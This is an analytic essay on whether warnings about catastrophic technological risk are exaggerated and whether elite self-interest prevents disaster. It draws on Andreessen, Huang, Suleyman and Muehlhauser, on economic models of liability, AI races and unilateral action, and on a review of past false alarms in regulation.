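# Pessimism and optimism about technological risk, and whether elite self-interest prevents catastrophe

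## The charges against warnings and the case for trusting elites

Catastrophic risk from technology is the chance that an invention will harm a large part of humanity. It includes existential risk, the chance that an invention will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear weapons, engineered germs and artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Critics of people who warn of such disasters tend to call the warnings exaggerated, bad for morale or unfair. Some also argue that the people in charge of a dangerous technology will take care to avoid a disaster because they would suffer from it like everyone else.

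The elites in this dispute are the small group of executives, investors, officials and leading scientists whose decisions shape how a society builds and uses a technology. The argument for trusting them, called the self-interest claim here, is that they will manage a technology's dangers well because they too would lose from a catastrophe. People who criticize the warnings often make the self-interest claim too, but a person can hold either view without the other.

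### Three charges

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backs AI start-ups, made nearly every complaint about the pessimists in one essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, put its length at nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen wrote that people who fear AI misjudge the danger, that their panic hinders work on serious problems, and that they portray the engineers who build AI as "reckless villains". These three charges concern odds, morale and blame, and evidence that would settle one is of little use for the others.

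Whether warners misjudge the odds is a question of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, since extinction happens at most once and would leave no one to do the scoring. People therefore look at the record of earlier warnings, which is hard to tally. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that later evidence shows was not there. A missed warning is correct and early, but nobody acts on it in time. A self-defeating warning looks false afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. For example, if an engineer warns that a dam will burst and the town reinforces it so that it holds, people may later count the warning as a false alarm.

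Demoralisation is a fall in people's belief that action can help, or in their willingness to act. It differs from fear and distress, since a frightened person may work very hard. Whether a warning demoralises people may depend a good deal on efficacy, a person's belief that a recommended action works and that he or she can carry it out. Experimenters can measure these responses by showing people alarming messages, but this doesn't test whether the messages are true. A patient may lose hope when a doctor says a tumour is inoperable, and the doctor may still be right. If warnings of doom do lower morale, that is a reason to think about how to phrase them, but it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

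The charge that warners spread blame too widely is partly about causes (who produces the danger, and who could have acted differently) and partly about consequences, since a warner who blames a whole profession may drive off the people whose help she needs. A person can agree with Andreessen on this charge and still judge a few groups much more harshly than he would, if they think, as the societal collapse researcher Luke Kemp does, that those groups produce the danger.

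Views about elites do not line up with any of the three charges. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Elites and AI*, collected opinions on whether elites would handle AI well, and cautioned that the collection did not represent any particular group. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher who worked on those dangers but was fairly hopeful. She argued that nobody benefits if AI runs away and kills everyone, so there is a lot of incentive to solve the problem together. Andreessen, by contrast, sees no danger of extinction from AI but trusts few of the people with power over it. He argues that big banks captured the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and that governments and activists turned the rules of social media into censorship.

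### The optimists' case

Andreessen bases his argument about the odds on history. He says every technology that mattered, from electric light to the car to the internet, set off a moral panic, by which he means a contagion of fear that the new thing will destroy the world or society. He grants that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, but he complains that panic inflates a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. A collection of old panics cannot support much more than that, because it only shows how often people were afraid. To estimate the odds, someone has to work out how often the fear was justified, by counting the warnings that came true as well as the ones that now look silly.

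Andreessen also argues that it is a "category error" to fear that AI will decide to kill humanity, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He says evolution never shaped it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The step from "not alive" to "no goals" is weak. Natural selection is one process that produces goal-directed behaviour, and only observation can show whether AI training is another. A machine can also do great damage whether or not anyone would call it alive. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks the warners for a testable hypothesis, including what would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near.

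Andreessen then questions the motives of people who warn about AI. Economists sort the supporters of a reform into "Baptists", who believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who stand to gain from it, terms taken from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Andreessen puts salaried AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers, compares the wider movement to an apocalypse cult, and suspects that AI developers who confess their fears are advertising the importance of their own work. He concedes that impugning motives is not enough. If a stake in the outcome disqualified a speaker, it would also disqualify Andreessen, who invests in AI companies.

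The a16z essay does treat self-interest as a force for good, but in answer to the fear that the owners of AI will keep its benefits to themselves. Andreessen argues that an owner makes the most money by selling to the whole world, so greed drives the price down until everyone has the product. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper ones. This argument is about who gets the benefits, and it does not carry over to catastrophe. Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen accepts one of the five common fears about AI, that it will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. If greed spreads AI to everyone, these groups will get it too. His remedy is to enforce existing law and use AI for defence, which depends heavily on whether the defenders keep up.

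Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the hardware that powers the AI industry, argues that doom talk does harm. On the No Priors podcast episode *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics* (January 2026), he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", as TechSpot reported. He thinks that when 90 percent of the messaging is about the end of the world, people get scared and hold back the investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

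Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* objected that Huang never explained how more money would make AI safer. The summary of the No Priors episode gives a partial answer. Huang regards safety as first of all a matter of performance, and in his view AI, like a car, has to work reliably before anyone can call it safe. Investment does improve safety in that sense, because a system that reasons better and invents fewer facts will cause fewer accidents. It does much less to protect against a terrorist using a system that works as intended. Huang's argument also assumes that warnings frighten investors away, which seems at odds with Nvidia's position as the world's most valuable company. He could answer that without the warnings investment would have been greater or better directed, but that would have to be measured.

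Huang also gave an example of a mistaken warning. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had predicted that within about five years hospitals would no longer need radiologists. Huang said that AI did spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists rose because studying scans is only one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease. This is a fair criticism of one employment forecast, but it has little bearing on forecasts of catastrophe.

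In January Huang still thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. But by July, in the Axios interview *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", said the same of the claim that it will destroy half of American jobs, and argued that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He urged policymakers not to restrict the technology over scenarios that have not materialised. That rule is workable for job losses, since a government can see employment fall and then respond, but applied to extinction it would mean never acting.

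Huang also questions motives. In September 2026 he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In January he had said that chief executives who ask governments for more regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions, because they run companies and speak up for themselves. TechSpot took this as a reference to Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who in September 2026 called on the industry to slow down. By the same reasoning, executives who oppose regulation are presumably speaking for their companies too. Huang treats executives' self-interest as grounds for suspicion, so neither of these two famous optimists argues that elite self-interest prevents catastrophe.

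### The warners' reply

Gizmodo turned the argument about motives on Huang himself. It granted that some companies use fear as marketing and want rules that lock in their lead, but pointed out that his fortune had grown by nearly 100 billion dollars since the AI boom began. Both observations may be correct, so the argument about motives favors neither side.

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book of warning with Michael Bhaskar, defines pessimism aversion as the tendency of people, "particularly elites", to ignore, downplay or reject narratives they see as overly negative. If they are right, the optimism of powerful people is poor evidence about the odds of catastrophe, because they would be optimistic whether the odds were high or low.

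Suleyman tells two stories about how people respond to such warnings. A few years after founding DeepMind, he told about a dozen of the technology industry's most influential founders and executives that AI could invade privacy, arm hackers and put large numbers of people out of work. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* with clubs and torches, and he said the pitchforks were coming for the people in the room. They stared blankly, then asked why the economic indicators showed no sign of this. They said that AI would create new demand and new jobs, and that people were smart and had always found solutions. Some years later, at a university seminar, a professor explained that DNA synthesisers were now cheap enough for a garage and that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience squirmed and said that surely someone could lock down the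 databases and surely the diseases were hard to make, and afterwards everyone, including Suleyman, went out for pizza.

The stories are weak evidence. They all come from Suleyman, who has a thesis to defend, and a speaker cannot easily tell a sound objection from an emotional reaction. The executives' point that new demand creates new jobs is ordinary economics, which Andreessen sets out at length. Suleyman admits that history is full of doomsayers who were wrong. The responses of his reviewers show how easily the label can be applied to anyone. Mitcham and Fuchs note that he accuses critics of technology, too, of falling into the trap, while a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly who understood the concept still found the book overly alarmist. Stronger evidence would show that elites reject dark forecasts more often than equally well-informed people do, or that they reject the ones that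 came true.

Suleyman also only partly agrees with other warners. He thinks people look away partly because they fear that if they looked, they would find everything futile, so demoralisation is part of his own account. In an interview about the book, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he told Rob Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had been a "seismic distraction" in policy circles, where completely nontechnical people had heard of little else. He said officials listened when he talked about misuse.

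Wiblin asked Suleyman why his new company, Inflection, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers if he wanted to buy time. Suleyman answered that the incentives to build such models were overwhelming, that they would be just as likely to be built if he stayed out, and that taking part gave him influence. He gave the example of the voluntary safety commitments that Inflection and six other companies had made at the White House. No law enforces these commitments, and he thought that some of them should become law. Suleyman was a well-informed member of the elite who was alarmed by the risks and had an interest in surviving them, but he continued to build the technology.

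### The 2013 argument for hope

The most careful version of the case for trusting elites comes from someone who did not believe it. In June 2013 Muehlhauser, in *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, laid out what he called an argument for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, and added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. It runs like this:

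1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI.
2. If they do, elites are likely to take safety measures.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If elites take them, the creation of AI will go just fine.

Muehlhauser said himself that the argument is rough and not deductively valid. A little probability shows one of the problems. Let *S* be the arrival of visible signals, *M* the taking of safety measures and *F* a good outcome. The chance that things go well by this route is

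*P*(*S*) × *P*(*M* given *S*) × *P*(*F* given *S* and *M*).

Suppose the three factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Each step is then likely, and the product is 0.58, not much better than a coin toss. (Things might also go well without any signals, by luck or by some other path, so this is a floor.)

Muehlhauser supported the first premise with the record of AI research up to then. He argued that new ideas often took years of tweaking before they worked, that progress in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly followed smooth curves, and that comparisons with human performance would come faster as the machines got closer. He still saw a more than 10 percent chance that no visible signals would come. Anyone can check this premise by asking whether abilities arrive gradually and whether observers notice in time. But elites can look at the same machines and disagree about whether they have seen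 a signal. By July 2026, as Axios reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing Washington to take the risks of the most advanced systems seriously, while Huang, who supplies both, was calling the worst of those risks nonsense. Agreement may also come late. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whom Muehlhauser quoted, pictured a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites that probably would not make a difference.

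The second premise is that personal and tribal selfishness favour reducing AI risk in a way that they may not favour dealing with climate change. The likely reason is that a runaway AI would kill the people who built it, while much of the damage from a warmer climate falls on others, and later. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, similarly argued in *Elites and AI* that even people who care nothing for the far future have a motive to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. Muehlhauser's reason for doubt was that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he listed the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He therefore used climate change as evidence on both sides, citing the large resources that governments devote to it but also counting it as a failure. That is a good reason to define success before looking at what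 leaders did when warned. It would be better still to compare decision-makers who stood to lose with similar ones who did not, because a leader who acts well may have had reasons other than self-interest.

The last premise, that the measures will suffice, had the most speculative support. Leaders could find good experts by simple rules such as looking for Nobel Prize winners, early AI systems could help make later ones safe, and arms races might not be insurmountable. Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably fall short. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had a better argument for optimism. He expected each problem of controlling AI to be only slightly harder than the one before, with slightly higher stakes. He also thought poor control would make products less useful, so companies would have a commercial incentive to keep working on it. His argument requires that small failures come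 before large ones and that they hurt the companies responsible. Outsiders can check both conditions by looking at what companies do after an accident and whether the next one is worse.

Asked whether elites would manage, Muehlhauser answered "probably not", and said the question deserved more investigation.

### Narrow and enlightened self-interest

"Selfishness favours it" can mean several things. Narrow self-interest is concern for this year's profit or rank, while enlightened self-interest is well informed and concerned with the long run. An executive with only narrow self-interest may well ship a dangerous product, since he gets his bonus in December and will have left before any disaster. The claim therefore holds only if elites have enlightened self-interest when they make the decision. A reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that the sort of technical change likely to precede human-level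 AI tends to shake up the social hierarchy, so the people with the long view may not be in charge by then.

Another commenter under the same post objected to writers who define self-interest as "solipsistic egoism", when most people care about their parents, partners and daughters. Including family helps the optimists' case somewhat, because an executive who wants his children to live has more to lose. But this broader definition still leaves out strangers, and many catastrophes would spare most of the elite while killing a large part of everyone else. Economists call harm that a decision does to people other than the decider an externality. The self-interest claim is strongest for disasters that kill everyone, and it weakens as a larger share of the harm falls on outsiders.

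Self-interest may not prevent even a total disaster. The economist James Miller, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, imagines a bettor at a racetrack who reads in the small print that the world will end if a certain long shot loses. The bettor stakes everything on that horse, since he will either win or have no further use for the money. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, though he did not say why. Miller's argument assumes that the world ends if the horse loses, whether or not the bettor backs it. Someone whose own choice could save the world would be a fool to ignore the losing case. But someone who is one investor among thousands, or who believes, as Suleyman did, that others will build the technology anyway, can be perfectly enlightened, want very much to live, and still invest.

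## Theory: when self-interest makes a decision-maker careful

The self-interest claim is strongest for someone who alone decides how to use a dangerous technology, understands the danger, has no rivals and would die in the disaster. Economists who study accidents model her as minimizing *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is what she spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as she spends more, and *L* is her own loss if it happens. She keeps adding precautions until another dollar spent on them reduces her expected loss by only a dollar.

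If *L* is her life, she will spend a lot to protect it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a value of around 10 million dollars for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that rate she would pay about 100,000 dollars to remove a 1 percent chance of dying, and a rich person would presumably pay much more. This caution doesn't require her to care about anyone else. She will still accept some danger when the next precaution costs more than it is worth to her.

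### Harm to other people

Now suppose the same accident would kill everyone in a country of 100 million people, and some precaution lowers its probability by one in a million. The precaution is worth 10 dollars to the decision-maker and a billion dollars to the country. If she has to pay for it herself, she will spend at most 10 dollars, or 50 if she cares about a husband and three children as much as herself. So her fear of death guarantees some care, but possibly far less than the country needs.

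The gap arises because she pays the whole cost of safety herself. If all 100 million people split the cost equally, she would pay a hundred-millionth of it and get a hundred-millionth of the safety, so her selfish choice would match the country's. Population size cancels out of the equations in Jones's model for the same reason, because everyone shares equally in the growth from AI and in the risk of extinction. A selfish decision-maker becomes dangerous to others when she gets more than her share of the profit or pays more than her share of the cost of precautions, and the founder of an AI company may well do both.

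Narrow self-interest ignores what future generations would lose in an extinction. *Possible divergence in AGI risk tolerance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that egoists may therefore tolerate far more extinction risk than people who count those generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion about selfish actors who value their own survival, and adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk. Presumably the worry is that selfish actors will launch sooner once a technique has lowered the risk to a level they accept.

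The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make people pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes what happens when they can't pay in full. A person with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 dollars like one of 30,000, because a court cannot take more than he has, so he weighs his precautions against losing 30,000 dollars and ignores the rest of the harm. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, people with very low assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

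One of his examples is an electric utility that owns 200 million dollars and runs a nuclear plant that could do a billion dollars of damage. Suppose (the other figures are only an illustration) that a safety system costs 5 million dollars and cuts the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents 10 million dollars of expected damage, so the utility ought to buy it. But the system saves the utility only 2 million, because the utility can lose no more than it owns, so the utility leaves it out. The utility may also build a plant that should not be built, because it weighs its profit against only a fifth of the damage.

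A negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they failed to take due care, does better in Shavell's model. Taking due care frees a firm from liability, so it can be worthwhile even for a firm that could not pay for the whole accident. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, added that how the two rules compare depends on whether care requires money or only effort.

The other remedies all have weaknesses. Firms with few assets tend not to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. A government can make insurance compulsory, which at least forces the utility to count the full expected damage before it builds. However, if the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the insured utility has less reason to train them. A government can also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum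 asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude parties who ought to take part, such as a small chemical company that could pay for the damage it will cause on average but not for the worst case. Direct safety rules depend on how well the regulator knows what to require.

Shavell also considers prison, on the grounds that someone who would gamble with his assets may not gamble with his freedom. Death is a harsher penalty than prison, and no court has to impose it. This is probably the soundest part of the self-interest claim: an executive who would die in the accident has something at stake that bankruptcy law cannot protect. But if an engineered germ killed a tenth of the population and ruined the company that made it, most of the company's executives would survive, and some might already have sold their shares. (The banks that failed in 2008 offer a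 way to check whether a larger personal stake makes executives more careful.)

### Rivals

Rivalry can make people reckless even when a disaster would kill them all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Muehlhauser credited Carl Shulman with the argument for hope, but this model, from a few months later, gives much less reason for hope.

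Each of *n* teams draws its capability at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

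Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the trim brings in ε*se*/μ. It costs ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. Setting the two equal gives

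*s* = μ/(*en*),

or total safety if μ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1 it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the risks. If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up matters, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

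| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams make every column worse here, but when μ is very large and teams know only their own capability, they help slightly because a weak team is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, more information increases the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands has a reason to hold back, because it may be sacrificing safety in a race it would have won anyway. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, it no longer has that reason.

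An optimist can argue that *e* is below 1 for most companies, because a value of 1 means being indifferent between a competitor's success and everyone's death, and few executives who want to live can feel that way. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities and an *e* of 0.1, the danger disappears once μ reaches 0.2. The model therefore gives some support to the self-interest claim where the rivals are companies that merely want to be first. That support doesn't extend to governments that regard each other's victory as a kind of destruction. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.

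How much a team minds losing also depends on whether technical progress is steady or accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, points out that with steady progress, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to speed up its own improvement, the first laboratory to reach that point could get many effective years ahead, and the pressure to race would grow. *Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that rivals might even start a conflict merely because they believe the other side is making progress.

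### Several deciders acting alone

Careful people can also do something reckless without competing at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each take some step on their own. All of them want only what is good for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the step is good. If one of them goes ahead it happens for all, so the most optimistic judge decides. When each of *N* agents has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging the step safe, the probability that somebody takes it is

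1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five actors each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If they held a majority vote and kept to the result, a wrong decision would require at least three of them to err, which happens less than 1 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues wrote about altruists, but the same problem applies to selfish people who want to survive. Fear of death does not stop the person who takes a dangerous step, because he doesn't think it will kill him. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, which Austin, as a grazier, had as much reason as anyone to want protected.

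The figure of 41 percent assumes that errors are independent. AI companies that rely on the same tests and read the same research will tend to be wrong together. If they always are, the chance that someone goes ahead falls back to 10 percent, and a vote would not lower it further. Agents who understand the problem can also correct for it. Each can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, much as a sensible bidder at an auction suspects that the highest bid is too high. In one version of the model, agents should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero when there are two of them, and at least 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasises this correction and objects to treating the curse as something that afflicts agents of every kind. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation,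 which typically requires an estimate of how many others could act.

Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that following the majority might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Ellsberg's leak also could not have killed everyone, and a good average record is little reassurance about an irreversible step.

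### What the decider stands to gain

In the examples so far, the decision-maker wanted to save money, beat a rival or do good. People might also knowingly accept a large risk of extinction for the chance that AI would make them much richer or let them live much longer.

Jones supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". How long people should keep using AI depends on how much they value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For Americans, he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example.

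How quickly it gets there depends on how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 ("log utility"), people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target ratio is 5. Americans have already passed that, so they should never start.

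This supports the optimists' belief that elites in particular will be careful. Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing to gamble than poor people, since they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes twice the average has a ratio of 13 and should refuse the AI from the start. Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for infinite consumption. With the same coefficient, it is about 7 percent for an average American, and his formula gives 0.7 percent for someone who consumes ten times as much.

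But wealth does much less to make a person cautious when the benefit is a longer life. If AI also halves the death rate, the average American should accept a 30 percent risk of extinction, and the formula still gives just over 25 percent for someone ten times richer. A rich person gains less from an extra dollar than others do, but wants an extra year of life as much as anyone. Jones wrote the formula for a whole society, so applying it to one person is a stretch, but the difference between 0.7 and 25 percent is too large to be an artifact of the method.

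In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers an extreme gain in life expectancy. He counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below 97 percent. Even if success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

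The 97 percent figure compares launching at once with never launching, and few people would face exactly that choice. Bostrom then assumes that safety improves with time, discounts the future and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. In many of these cases, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years while researchers test the real system. The pause is short because people keep dying during it, at about 2.5 percent a year if they have 40 years left on average.

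That makes the decision-maker's age and health important. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5. An average person with a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year would have about a 93 percent chance (0.95 × 0.975) of living to see the benefits, against 90 percent if the launch happened now. But a leader with a 6 percent chance of dying that year would have only about an 89 percent chance (0.95 × 0.94) by waiting, and so would do better by launching now. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick should prefer earlier dates and people who are comfortable and secure should prefer later ones, but a rich old man belongs to both groups. Love for his grandchildren might make him more patient, though Bostrom thinks such ties roughly cancel out, since young people also love their parents. Bostrom also mentions that the people who launch a successful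 system might gain unusual profit and glory.

Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent. In the paper's online discussion, the reply to critics was that counting only existing people may be one part of a sensible ethics but is not a complete view. The self-interest claim hardly depends on who is right about ethics, because selfish leaders would not count future generations either. If Bostrom's arithmetic is even roughly correct, some of these leaders could want very much to live and still choose a gamble that most people would find horrifying.

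### A worked example

A small example, purely an illustration, puts rivalry and personal gain together. A company leader can launch an AI system now, with a 10 percent risk that it kills everyone, or wait a year, after which the risk is 5 percent. If she waits, a rival launches first with probability *q*, at 10 percent risk. Survival is worth 1 to her, and being the one who launches is worth a further *w* if she survives. Her two options are worth

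launching: 0.9(1 + *w*)

waiting: (1 − *q*) × 0.95(1 + *w*) + 0.9*q*.

With no rival (*q* = 0), waiting is better however large the prize, because she gets the same prize with a better chance of living to enjoy it. At *q* = 0.1, she launches if *w* is more than 1, meaning she values winning more than her life. At *q* = 0.5, she launches if *w* is more than about 0.06. A leader who values winning a tenth as much as her life would then launch, although everyone's chance of survival is 90 percent if she launches and 92.5 percent if she waits.

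In general, if *q* is above 1/19, or about 5 percent, she launches when *w* is greater than (1 − *q*)/(19*q* − 1). Below that level, no prize is big enough to make her launch. If the rival is in the same position, each one's *q* is a guess about what the other will do. Both wait if they are nearly certain the other will wait. But the same two decision-makers, no more selfish or less informed, both launch for a modest prize if each thinks the other is equally likely to launch or wait.

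### Trust and agreements

The standard reply to models of this sort is that companies and governments deal with each other many times. A firm that cuts corners may gain this year but lose for years afterwards, as customers, regulators and partners stop trusting it. Suppose it gains 10 now and loses 2 every year after. If its leaders value each year at 90 percent of the one before, the losses add up to 18, which is more than the gain, so caution is in the firm's interest. At 80 percent they add up to only 8, and cutting corners is the better choice for the firm. Enlightened self-interest gives more weight to the future than narrow self-interest does, and an executive who expects to leave soon will behave like the less patient firm.

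Concern for reputation works best at preventing failures that are small, frequent and visible. It does little to prevent a disaster that no customers would survive, or to restrain a firm that expects a lead so large that it will never need anyone's trust again.

Agreements can work even then if each side can check on the other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust, share discoveries, merge into joint projects or agree to leave the race equilibrium together. In the worked example, an agreement only has to convince the leader that *q* is below 5 percent; it doesn't have to change her values. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let people see the danger in existing systems rather than imagine it. AI companies have made safety pledges, but a pledge that rivals cannot verify may not lower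 *q* much.

Checking can backfire in the race model, since teams that learn one another's capabilities may race harder. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Bostrom warns that some parties to an international pause might cheat with covert programs, or that accusations of cheating might start a conflict. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent, because one party's mistaken refusal can block it. If a worthwhile pause requires five signatures and each party has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41 percent of the time.

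### What the numbers rest on

Nobody has measured *e*, μ, *q* or *w* for a real AI company, and small changes in such numbers can greatly change the results. When Jones doubles the assumed yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent, the best length of use under log utility drops from 40 years to zero. The calculations can also be wrong. *The AI Dilemma*, which extends Jones's model to allow for a pause, was corrected in August 2025 because an error in the code had led it to settle on a local optimum. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile after all.

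It is also unclear whether leaders think in this way. Jones, in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, says that AI developers and investors acknowledge that the technology could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. So they know about the trade-off, but they may never have worked out how much risk they would accept. Suleyman's remark that the big models would be just as likely to be built without him is closer to this kind of reasoning, because it implies that *q* is nearly 1, and at that value the leader in the example launches for almost any prize. But he said it when an interviewer asked him to justify his company, and he may have found this reason after he had already decided.

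## Reviews of past warnings: how many were false alarms

The criticism that pessimists misjudge the odds is partly about their track record, which a few researchers have tried to tally.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough count concerns regulation. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, say that it produces needless rules against imaginary dangers. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a European Environment Agency chapter, examined 88 cases that critics had cited as examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had compiled the list for an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing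 experts on regulation. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and reports, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

Hansen and Tickner identified four false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had suspected a danger and acted on it, with a ban, a label or some other measure, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that danger. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and at journal articles if there was nothing else.

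| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| An alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

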